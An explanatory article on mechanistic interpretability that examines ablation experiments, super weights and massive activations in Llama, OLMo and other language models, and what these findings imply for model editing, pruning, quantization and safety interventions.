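# Tiny critical components in neural networks and what they mean for safety interventions

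## What removing a part of a network can show

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies whatever passes through it, and even a fairly small model has several billion of them. Training sets the weights through many small corrections. Nobody decides what any one weight is for, so researchers have to study the trained model to learn how it works. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, and one of its basic methods is to remove a part of the model and see what goes wrong.

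In some models, changing one weight or a handful of neurons leaves the model unable to write coherent text. Other small parts seem to matter for a single skill or for refusing harmful requests. This matters for AI safety because several methods for making models safer change selected weights or assume that a behaviour is located in a particular part of the network. A removal experiment usually shows less than the first dramatic result suggests, which limits how far it can support these methods.

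### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. One example is Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. It first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each one. In "she rowed to the bank", for example, the token "bank" gets one such vector. The vector then passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

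Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. When the vector for "bank" enters a layer, 32 attention heads process it in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, and does the same for every earlier token. It then compares the query for "bank" with all the keys and turns the resulting scores into shares that sum to one. These shares determine how much of each token's value the head copies to "bank". For example, a head might copy information from "rowed" that marks the bank as a river's.

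The feed-forward block comes next and processes each token separately. It expands the token's 4,096 numbers to 11,008 and applies a nonlinear function. Each of the 11,008 intermediate units is a neuron. The block's last matrix, the down-projection, maps the 11,008 values back to 4,096, so each of its weights links one neuron to one entry of the residual stream.

With h for the stream, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer in two lines:

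h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

After the last layer, the stream equals the first vector plus everything the blocks added to it, so we can speak of one component's contribution. Removing a component drops its term from the sum and also changes every later term that depended on it. The formulas leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard overall size before each block reads it. The scale depends on the whole vector, so one enormous entry shrinks all the others.

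After the last layer, the model uses another matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model's weights are the same for every text, but its activations, the values it computes with those weights, vary with the text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, including one that declines some requests.

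### Taking a part out

Ablation means removing or replacing a component of a trained network to see what changes. Ablating a single weight is simple because setting it to zero removes its term from a sum. Ablating a head or neuron is harder. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on some other text.

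Setting a component's output to zero often does more than remove information. Suppose that one number in a head's output lies between 38 and 42 on every text. Later layers were trained only on values near 40 and may depend on them. Replacing the number with its mean, 40, removes only the small variation, which is all the number could convey about a particular text. Replacing it with zero also removes the constant 40 and gives later layers a value they never received in training. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that such a zero can itself act as a strong signal. If the model then fails, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which zeroed attention heads in reasoning models, accordingly treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

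Replacing a component's output with its mean can introduce a value the component never produces. For example, a component that outputs +10 on half of all texts and −10 on the rest has a mean of zero. Resampling avoids this because every replacement is a value the component actually produced, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled option for that reason. Both methods leave in place whatever stays constant across texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage, since it lets a researcher study one narrow task without disturbing more general abilities such as grammar. But it also means that neither method can test whether the whole model depends on a constant value.

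### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of general damage is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next in a real text. If four successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. If the last probability fell to 1/1,024 and the others stayed the same, the perplexity would rise to 16.

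Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The intact 7B model scores a little over 5 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Published figures differ slightly (5.12 in some papers, 5.47 in others), most likely because the experimenters gave the model different amounts of preceding text, so comparisons are safest within one study.

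Engineers routinely perform large-scale ablation when they prune models, permanently setting a large share of the weights to zero to make the models cheaper to run. In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights in every layer of Llama 2 70B without retraining it. Their method uses sample text to estimate which weights can be removed with little harm, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Perplexity rose from 3.12 to 3.77, and the average score on six benchmarks fell from 65.2 to 63.0. Removing more than three billion weights from the 7B model raised its perplexity from 5.12 to 6.04.

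The damage sets in gradually at first. With another method, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, pruned Llama 2 13B to different depths, starting from an intact perplexity of 4.57:

| Share of weights removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.57 |
| 30% | 4.72 |
| 50% | 5.32 |
| 60% | 6.33 |
| 70% | 10.52 |

Performance can collapse when a larger share of the weights is removed. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 6,477 after a common method removed 90% of its weights at once. Removing the same share in stages, with some training in between, kept perplexity at 21.

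This baseline needs two qualifications. Newer small models tolerate less pruning. In the experiments of Kong and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B lost eight benchmark points at 50%. Benchmarks can also overstate how well a pruned model works. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted eight attention blocks from a 7B model from the company Mistral. Its average on multiple-choice tests stayed at about 70, while its average on tasks that require writing out an answer fell from 22 to 13. When they deleted eight feed-forward blocks instead, the multiple-choice average was still 64, but the writing average was 0.8. Picking one of four options takes a single rough judgement, whereas in writing each token becomes input for the next, so errors accumulate.

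The choice of weights also matters. When Kong and colleagues deleted the half of the weights with the smallest values, ignoring the inputs those weights multiply, the 7B model's perplexity rose to 14.89. Pruning therefore shows that a well-chosen half of a model is largely dispensable, but it does not show whether any particular weight is. Collapse after the loss of one weight is surprising because a network that can lose three billion and still write looks robust.

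### Four claims in one sentence

When ablating a component wrecks a behaviour, saying that the behaviour "lives" there could mean that the component is necessary for the behaviour, that it is sufficient for it, that it stores the relevant information, or that changing it is a good way to change the behaviour. A component can be necessary without meeting the other three conditions. For example, a house's main fuse is necessary for the lights, because removing it turns them all off. It is not sufficient, because the lights also need mains power and bulbs. It doesn't store light or a record of which lamps were on. Removing it is also a poor way to darken the kitchen, because that cuts power to the fridge too.

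Papers easily shift between these claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) checked 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read more strongly than their evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and it graded verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than the field's findings.

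Ablation most directly tests whether a component is necessary, and only for the texts in the test. Even for those texts, it can understate or overstate the component's importance. After researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input, so a small effect does not prove that a head did nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the opposite error with an example from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but birds that lose the region permanently sing badly for a while and then recover. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream, and a sudden ablation in a network may do the same.

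To test whether components are sufficient for a prediction, a researcher runs the reverse experiment, keeping only those components and replacing everything else. The result depends heavily on the replacement values. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when the experimenters removed the components behind a prediction. When they kept only those components, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros elsewhere and in 3% with resampled values. The 33% figure is less trustworthy because the zeros also deleted components that had been working against the prediction. Even a clear success would not rule out that another set of components could do the same job.

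To show that a component stores something, a researcher needs evidence that the information is there and that the model uses it from there. Reading the information from the model's activations is not enough, because researchers can often train a small classifier to read a property, such as a grammatical feature, even when the model's task does not require it. Ablation alone is not enough either, because removing a part that the network needs to function would destroy recall of a fact even if the fact were stored elsewhere.

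There is direct evidence against the last claim, that the important place is the right place to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, could state correctly. For each fact, they scrambled the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see where the answer came back. Separately, they edited feed-forward weights at various layers to make the model give a false answer. If the claim were right, edits should have worked best at the layers where restoration worked best. The correlation between edit success and restoration success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success,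 and adding the location of the fact raised that only to 94.8%. The claim could still be true if restoring activations is a poor test of where a fact is stored, but the test would still not help anyone choose where to edit.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) found that fine-tuning only a model's most critical individual weights reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing.

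The small components that researchers have found so far fall roughly into three kinds. Without some of them, such as a single weight in Llama-7B, a model writes nonsense on every subject. Others serve one skill, and a model that loses them keeps its other skills. A third kind affects safety behaviour, such as a small set of weights behind refusal in Llama 2 Chat. Four interventions depend on telling these kinds apart. Model editing rewrites a fact by changing a few weights, and does wide damage if the model also needs those weights for everything else. Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which requires more than blocking the model's usual way of retrieving it. Safety training teaches a model to refuse, and may be easy to undo if it changed very little. Tamper-resistant safeguards have to withstand an attacker who has the weights and can run the same ablations.

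## The single weight whose removal breaks Llama-7B

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-7B, which Meta released in early 2023, stopped producing intelligible text when a single weight was set to zero. That weight is one of about 45 million in the down-projection of the model's third layer, and it connects neuron 7,003 to entry 3,968 of the residual stream. Given the prompt "My favorite condiment is", the intact model continued with a remark about mustard, while the altered model produced punctuation, Greek letters and a Chinese character. The paper calls a weight like this a super weight.

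| Llama-7B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Without the super weight, but with its large activation restored | 721 | 50.1% |

The 7,000 weights are a control. They were the largest in the model apart from the super weight, and some were larger than it, yet removing all of them lowered accuracy by less than one point. So the super weight's importance can't come from its size.

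Yu and colleagues describe the damaged model as guessing, which is nearly right. Pure guessing would average about 30% on these tests. Most of the model's remaining ability was in picking from a list. It still scored 59.9% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense with two options per question. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage itself, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

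### Finding it in one forward pass

Testing every weight by removal would take almost seven billion runs. The shortcut that Yu and colleagues found relies on how a down-projection computes its output. Write x_k for the value of neuron k at some token, and W_jk for the weight that links neuron k to entry j of the stream. The block adds this sum to entry j:

y_j = W_j1 x_1 + W_j2 x_2 + … + W_jH x_H, where H = 11,008

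Normally the sum has thousands of small terms that partly cancel. But if one neuron has an enormous value and its weight is also unusually large, their product swamps the rest, and y_j is roughly W_jk x_k. To take invented numbers, a neuron value of 400 and a weight of 2 contribute 800, while all the other terms together might come to 3. An extreme output then points back to one weight. The search goes as follows:

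1. Run a single prompt through the model and record, for every layer, the largest value entering the down-projection and the largest value leaving it.
2. Look for a layer with a spike on both sides. In Llama-7B this is the third layer.
3. Read off the positions. The input spike is at neuron 7,003, which gives the weight's column in the matrix, and the output spike is at entry 3,968, which gives its row.
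4. Set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the very large activations have mostly gone.
5. Measure perplexity and accuracy without the weight, to see whether the model needed it.

The last step matters because a spike only marks a candidate weight. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. Wesel used an adapted version of the team's code, which looks for values above 50 on both sides. Some spikes appeared with the demonstration prompt but not in an average over 100 varied prompts, and in every model but one, removing the candidate weights did no harm.

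Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each of the nine models they list, all in down-projections. One is in the 25th of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, although they describe super weights as always being in an early layer. Several super weights in one model often share a row. All four in OLMo-7B write to entry 269 of the stream, and all three in Llama 30B write to entry 5,633. This pattern may help explain why a model has several super weights, since the model may need a very large value in a particular entry and get it from whichever neurons happen to supply it. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B have their super weights in the same places as the original models, so the weights probably form during the first, long phase of training.

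*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports a different search. The researchers fed each model the special token that marks the beginning of a text and ranked the neurons in an early feed-forward block by how large their values became. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, the top neuron feeds a super weight on the other team's list.

### What the weight does

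A huge value written to the residual stream in the third layer stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In Llama-7B, this value persists through most of the network at the same position and almost the same size, whatever the prompt. Yu and colleagues call it the super activation. It is one of the massive activations that other researchers had already described, which affect how later layers distribute attention. Removing the super weight shrinks the super activation by 75%.

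To measure how much of the damage comes from losing the super activation, researchers removed the weight and then restored the activation by hand at the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, a little over 40% of what the model had lost. That figure may overstate the recovery, because two of the seven restored scores, on HellaSwag and Winogrande, match the intact model's to two decimal places, while the other five stay more than ten points short. This looks like a copying error in the results, and without those two tests the recovery is about 31%.

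Perplexity recovered much less, falling from 1,211 to 721, a level at which the model's output is still incoherent. Perplexity grows exponentially with the model's average error per token, so its logarithm is a fairer measure of damage. On that scale, restoring the activation undid only about a tenth of the damage. One likely reason is that the super activation sits at a single token, usually the first, whereas the weight multiplies neuron 7,003 at every token, so restoring the activation doesn't replace the weight's contribution at the other tokens.

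Removing the weight also changed which words Llama-7B was likely to predict. Across 500 passages, "the" became roughly twice as likely, the full stop five times as likely and the comma ten times as likely, while words with more content became less likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, the very common words that carry little meaning.

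The rise in stopwords could be a symptom of the model's collapse rather than a sign that the weight normally suppresses them. A model that can no longer use the context should predict the most common tokens, which in English include punctuation marks and words like "the". Breaking the model another way, to the same perplexity, and counting stopwords again would help separate the two explanations.

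The team wanted to apply the finding to quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The simplest method spaces a fixed set of levels evenly between the smallest and largest values and rounds everything to the nearest level. With 256 levels between −1 and 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart. Adding a single value of 1,000 widens the gap to almost 4, so nearly all the ordinary values round to the same number. Yu and colleagues therefore set the super activation aside, rounded the other values to 8 bits, then restored the super activation at higher precision. Plain rounding had raised Llama-7B's perplexity from 5.68 to 5.83. Protecting the one value lowered it to 5.74, close to the 5.71 of SmoothQuant, an established method that adjusts every channel and needs sample data. The gain was larger in OLMo-7B (8.70 down to 7.80, against 7.51 for the unquantized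 model) and almost zero in Llama 2 7B.

Similar treatment helps with weights. Clipping the other outliers, rounding to 4 bits and then restoring the super weight let larger blocks of weights share one scale with less loss of quality. AWQ, an earlier compression method that automatically searches for weights to protect, multiplied Llama-7B's super weight by 12 before rounding.

### Whether every model has one

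A search that uses one prompt could pick up quirks of that prompt. To check for this, Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 samples from WikiText-2 through OLMo-1B, an open 16-layer model, and recorded which weight positions produced the largest spikes. Nine positions did so in all 1,000 samples. The next most frequent position appeared in 633, and only 58 positions appeared at all. The set had settled after about 100 samples. The spikes are therefore a stable feature of the model, at least on Wikipedia text.

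A position can spike regularly without being critical, though. The nine positions are spread over layers 1 to 12, but the published list has only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in the same early layer. Removing those two alone raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951.

The same team then tried removal in ten models. For five of them (OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B), they used coordinates from Yu and colleagues, and perplexity rose at least 370-fold. OLMo-7B's perplexity went from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. This again shows that multiple-choice scores can stay fairly high when perplexity rises sharply. The team had no coordinates for the other five models, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections, and perplexity changed by less than 0.2% in every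 case. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

This experiment can't support that conclusion, because the search method changed along with the models, and no model in the comparison was tested with both methods. The null results are also what we would expect from the control in Llama-7B, where removing thousands of very large weights did little. Qwen2.5 1.5B, one of the five unaffected models, has larger top weights than OLMo-1B. The paper largely concedes the point in its appendix, which notes that size alone does not identify super weights and that the spike search may find critical positions that a ranking by size misses.

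Other experiments give a better idea of what a proper search would find in those five models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, zeroed the very large activations at the point where they first appear. Perplexity rose from 9 to 6,249 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 7 to 18,441 in Llama 3.2 3B. Removing the largest weights had harmed neither model. Zeroing a few activations is a different intervention from zeroing one weight, and several weights might produce these activations together. But both models clearly depend on the activations, so a search could try to trace them back to the weights that produce them.

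Llama 3.1 8B is probably vulnerable too, though the evidence comes from related models. Llama 3 8B collapsed when Subramanian and colleagues used the published coordinates. In the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights feeding five neurons in one early layer, about 0.00004% of the model, and perplexity rose from 1.4 to 1,786.

Gemma 2 9B, from Google, looks like a real exception. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing its massive activations raised perplexity only from 6.4 to 7.1. Oh and colleagues could delete all the weights feeding the neurons in the block they targeted without noticeably hurting performance. They point out that Gemma 2 has an extra normalisation step after each attention and feed-forward block, which rescales the block's output before it joins the residual stream. This may stop any one block from writing an overwhelming value, but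 nobody has shown that it is the cause. OLMo 2 7B is another likely exception. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in it, whereas zeroing those in the older OLMo 7B raised perplexity from 7 to 15,550.

Some models probably lack super weights, as Subramanian and colleagues claim, but their conclusion about the Llama models in their sample is probably wrong. It is still unclear whether Qwen2.5 1.5B has a super weight.

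### Training the important weights

If a few weights matter this much, training only those might look like a cheap way to change a model. Subramanian and colleagues tested the idea on 2,251 training questions from ARC-Easy. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. They froze everything in OLMo-1B except the weights they had selected:

| Part of OLMo-1B trained | Numbers trained | Accuracy |
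|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| "Super weights", top 100 | 100 | 25.3% |
| "Super weights", top 4,096 | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| The top 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.6% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| Low-rank update to the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.9% |
| Low-rank update to the down-projections | 1.3 million | 68.8% |

Training the selected weights destroyed the ability it was supposed to improve. OLMo-7B also fell to about 26%, from 73.3%. Training the same number of weights at random positions in the same kind of matrix gave a small improvement, so training so few weights does not always fail.

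A low-rank update works differently. The best-known version, LoRA, leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

Here r is the rank, a small number such as 8, and α sets the strength of the update. With r = 8, for one of OLMo-1B's 2,048 × 2,048 attention matrices, B is 2,048 × 8 and A is 8 × 2,048. Training adjusts the 32,768 numbers in B and A, which shift all 4.2 million entries of W in a coordinated way. In the version that trains attention matrices, the model learned the task even though the super weights never changed, since they are in the down-projections.

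The table uses quotation marks because Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so a set of 100 or 4,096 must consist almost entirely of other weights. Subramanian and colleagues describe filling the set with the largest weights, the same ranking that picked out harmless weights in five other models, although a passage on limitations refers to coordinates from the spike search. They showed that training only a model's largest weights wrecks the model, but they did not train the two published weights by themselves, so those two may or may not be responsible.

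The control is also limited to a single random draw in one model. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, none of the reported training methods beat the original model's 61.6% accuracy. The low-rank updates stayed within a few points of it, while training the 1,000 largest weights reduced accuracy to chance.

The cause of the collapse is less clear. Subramanian and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, which produces a large gradient and so a large update. Training changed the selected weights by 8% on average, and one changed by 31%. Their theory also predicts that the loss should curve roughly 100 times more sharply around these weights than around others. When they measured this in a small Qwen model, the average ratio was 2.5 and the median was 0.86, so the curvature at a typical position was no higher than at a random one.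 They also used one learning rate throughout, so they did not test whether smaller steps would have avoided the collapse.

Even with these doubts, the results agree with Hase and colleagues' finding, from editing facts, that an important place need not be a good place to intervene. Scaling the super weight improves accuracy only slightly. When Yu and colleagues multiplied it by various factors up to 3, the best factor raised Llama-7B's average accuracy from 70.1% to 70.5%. The gain was 0.1 points or less in Llama 13B, Llama 30B and Mistral 7B. Some of the improvement is probably luck, since the team chose each factor by its score on the same tests.

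The collapse also doesn't show that the super weight stores anything irreplaceable. In *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, an independent researcher zeroed one of OLMo-1B's two super weights, which raised perplexity on a slice of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then froze the model and trained only an addition to the row that had contained the weight, to match the intact model's predictions. After 400 steps on a laptop, perplexity was down to 25.2, reversing 93% of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

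The repair was spread over tens of entries in the row instead of just restoring the old weight, and keeping only the 16 largest made the model considerably worse. Every entry in that row writes to the same dimension of the residual stream, so the patch may have rebuilt the missing large value from other neurons. This was one short run on one small model, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lost weight held knowledge found nowhere else.

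Training can also reduce a model's dependence on a few weights before they are removed. While fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Oh and colleagues randomly switched off the weights feeding its five most extreme neurons, often at first and then less and less. They later permanently zeroed the weights feeding the top three. With DoRA, a variant of LoRA, an ordinarily fine-tuned model fell from 76.1% to 40.3% on their tests, while the model trained with random switching fell only from 76.4% to 72.7%. The protection was much weaker with plain LoRA, where the model trained with random switching scored only 47.7% after the weights were zeroed.

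## Massive activations in Llama 2 and why zeroing them is destructive

Part of the effect of Llama-7B's super weight comes from writing one enormous value into the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already found such values in many models and named them massive activations. They define a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer.

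Llama 2 7B usually has four massive activations. They occur in entries 1,415 and 2,533 of the residual stream's 4,096 entries, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In one example, their sizes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. They appear abruptly in the second layer, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In Llama 2 13B, the entries are 2,100 and 4,743, and only the first token has large values there, whatever word it is.

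### Zero against the mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what these values do by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. In one test they set the values to zero, and in another they set each value to its average over 100 texts from another collection.

| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Llama 2 13B: accuracy |
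|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The team measured perplexity on WikiText and averaged accuracy over five multiple-choice tests. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of median-sized values, which did no harm. The infinite perplexity is probably an arithmetic overflow, since softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 7B with the beginning-of-text token in place and got a perplexity of 8,977.

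The model predicts just as well when each of the four numbers is fixed at its mean for every text, so it doesn't need them to carry information about the text. They vary little even when they aren't fixed, and the largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term, the constant b in y = Wx + b.

Zeroing alone would have made these values look necessary for whichever skill the researchers happened to test. (Some model edits that wreck a whole model also do their damage at the first token.)

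### What normalisation does with a spike

The harm comes from the normalisation step before each block. Llama uses RMS normalisation, which divides every entry of a token's vector by the root mean square of all d entries:

h̃_i = h_i / √((h_1² + h_2² + … + h_d²) / d)

The normalisation then multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which this example leaves out. Suppose the first token in Llama 2 7B has its two massive activations at their average values of 2,557 and −1,507, and each of the other 4,094 entries is 0.2. The squares add up to about 8.81 million, nearly all of it from the two massive activations. Dividing by 4,096 and taking the square root gives 46.4, so the normalisation divides every entry by 46.4. If the massive activations are zeroed first, the root mean square is only 0.2.

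| Entry | Before normalisation | After, with the spikes | After, with the spikes zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First spike | 2,557 | 55.1 | 0 |
| Second spike | −1,507 | −32.5 | 0 |
| Each of the others | 0.2 | 0.0043 | 1.0 |

Zeroing two numbers makes the other 4,094 about 230 times larger if they all have the median magnitude of 0.2. In the real model, some entries are several times that size, so the factor is probably nearer 100.

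In the intact model, every block from the third layer until near the end receives almost the same vector for the first token, whatever the text. That vector has two large entries and thousands close to zero, so almost nothing of the word itself remains. After zeroing, those blocks receive the word's own content at a strength that never occurred in training. Setting the spikes to their mean does no damage because it leaves the divisor at about 46.

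### Attention sinks

A distorted first token matters more because, in many heads, the other tokens give it most of their attention, regardless of its content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues saw attention concentrate on the same two tokens that have the massive activations, from the third layer onwards, right after those activations appear. Before the softmax, the scores for these two tokens were slightly positive, while the scores for ordinary tokens were mostly negative.

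Small differences in score produce large differences in attention. Suppose that 20 ordinary tokens score −4 each and the first token scores 1. The first token then gets 88% of the attention, and the other 20 share 12%. If the first token's score also falls to −4, the others share 95%, and the head copies in a mixture of their content that it had mostly left out before.

Sinks are useful because a head's attention shares have to sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. It can instead attend to a token whose value vector is the same on every text. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the output of attention into the part from the sink tokens and the part from all the others, and found that the sink part was nearly identical at every position. A head that puts most of its attention on sink tokens therefore adds little more than a constant.

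Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the first token attracts so much attention. Two entries dominate its normalised vector, so its key is a fixed mixture of only two rows of the key matrix and is nearly the same for every text. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the other keys. In the remaining heads they don't, and attention depends on the content of the text.

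An experiment on Llama 3.2 1B supports the causal link. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one number in the first token's vector just before the feed-forward block that produces the massive activations. When they pushed that number far enough below zero, the massive activations disappeared, and the first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to 46%. Some of the remaining 46% is unavoidable because the first token can attend only to itself. In a ten-token sentence, even uniform attention would give it an average of 29%.

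### Where the values come from

Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, two per layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced a massive activation through them. The fourth block, the second layer's feed-forward block, adds huge values to certain entries in the residual stream. The blocks after it add 100 to 1,000 times less to those entries, so the huge values persist until the 62nd block adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. This returns the entries to normal before the model makes its prediction.

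To see how one block can produce such a jump, it helps to open up the feed-forward block. In Llama it multiplies its normalised input h by two matrices, W_gate and W_up, passes the first result through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the two results neuron by neuron:

FeedForward(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

For large positive z, SiLU(z) is almost equal to z. Each neuron's value is then close to the product of two weighted sums of the same input. If the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction, the product is nearly a square. For an entry k of the stream that spikes, Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduce the whole block to

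y_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

Here s is a unit vector, s · h measures how far the input h points along it, and λ_k is the gain for entry k. Doubling s · h quadruples the output. All the spiking entries have nearly the same s, so they spike together, in a fixed ratio set by their gains.

Almost any token produces a spike if it comes first. The team tried all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary at the first position, and 31,887 did. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns it towards s. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and end up pointing in the same direction.

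The gain λ_k is large where the down-projection contains an abnormally large weight, such as a super weight. Yu and colleagues list Llama 2 7B's super weight in the second layer, where it writes to entry 2,533, and Llama 2 13B's in the fourth layer, where it writes to entry 4,743. Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations in both entries, first appearing in those same layers. Removing a super weight therefore takes away most of a constant that the later layers rely on, although the partial recovery in Llama-7B suggests that the weight has other effects.

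*House of Cards* tests how much else such a block does. In Llama 3 8B, Oh and colleagues zeroed the gate and up weights of the five neurons with the largest values in the second layer. Perplexity rose from 5.75 to 105, and average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 39.4%. They then kept those five neurons and zeroed the same weights for all the others in the block, several thousand times as many. Perplexity rose only to 10.15, and accuracy was still 71.0%.

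Oh and colleagues infer that pre-training concentrates its learning on these weights. The result fits a more modest reading at least as well, in which the model needs this block to write the constant and can mostly do without whatever else the block computes. Results for the larger models were more mixed. Llama 3 70B kept a low perplexity of 3.47 with only five neurons left, but its accuracy dropped from 80.1% to 59.4%.

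### Disagreement over the trigger

Mao and colleagues dispute part of this account. The quadratic formula assumes that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged, and they tested this in six models by comparing the values before and after the function. In Llama 2 7B, the two sets of values pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but in Qwen2.5 1.5B the similarity was only 0.23. They conclude that only Llama 2 7B approximately meets the assumption.

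They propose that a single entry of the block's input acts as the trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B this is entry 894. For the first token of one random text it stood at 8.8, while every other entry was below 2 in size. If x is the value of this entry, they prove that for large x the output approaches

y ≈ x² (α_1 ω_1 + α_2 ω_2 + …)

where ω_j is neuron j's column of the down-projection, scaled to length one. The coefficient α_j multiplies the neuron's gate weight and up weight for that entry by the original length of the column, and it is zero if the gate weight is not positive. In Llama 3.2 1B, one neuron accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients, so the output is essentially a copy of that neuron's column, which already has the shape of a massive activation.

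As a test, they fed the block random numbers. It produced massive activations when they swapped the largest number into entry 894, but not when they swapped it into entry 0 or entry 1,742. In Llama 2 7B, the method picks out two neurons, including neuron 7,890, which feeds the published super weight.

The two accounts are closer than Mao and colleagues suggest. They measured SiLU's effect across all the neurons in the block, but only a few neurons produce the spike, and their own proof relies on SiLU leaving large positive inputs almost unchanged in those neurons. Both accounts explain the spike with a quadratic term. They still differ on whether the trigger is a direction spread over many entries or, in practice, one entry. The newer account may also explain why the search for a super weight in Qwen2.5 1.5B was inconclusive. Three neurons in that model's second layer produce the spike together,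 so removing one weight might not be enough to break the model.

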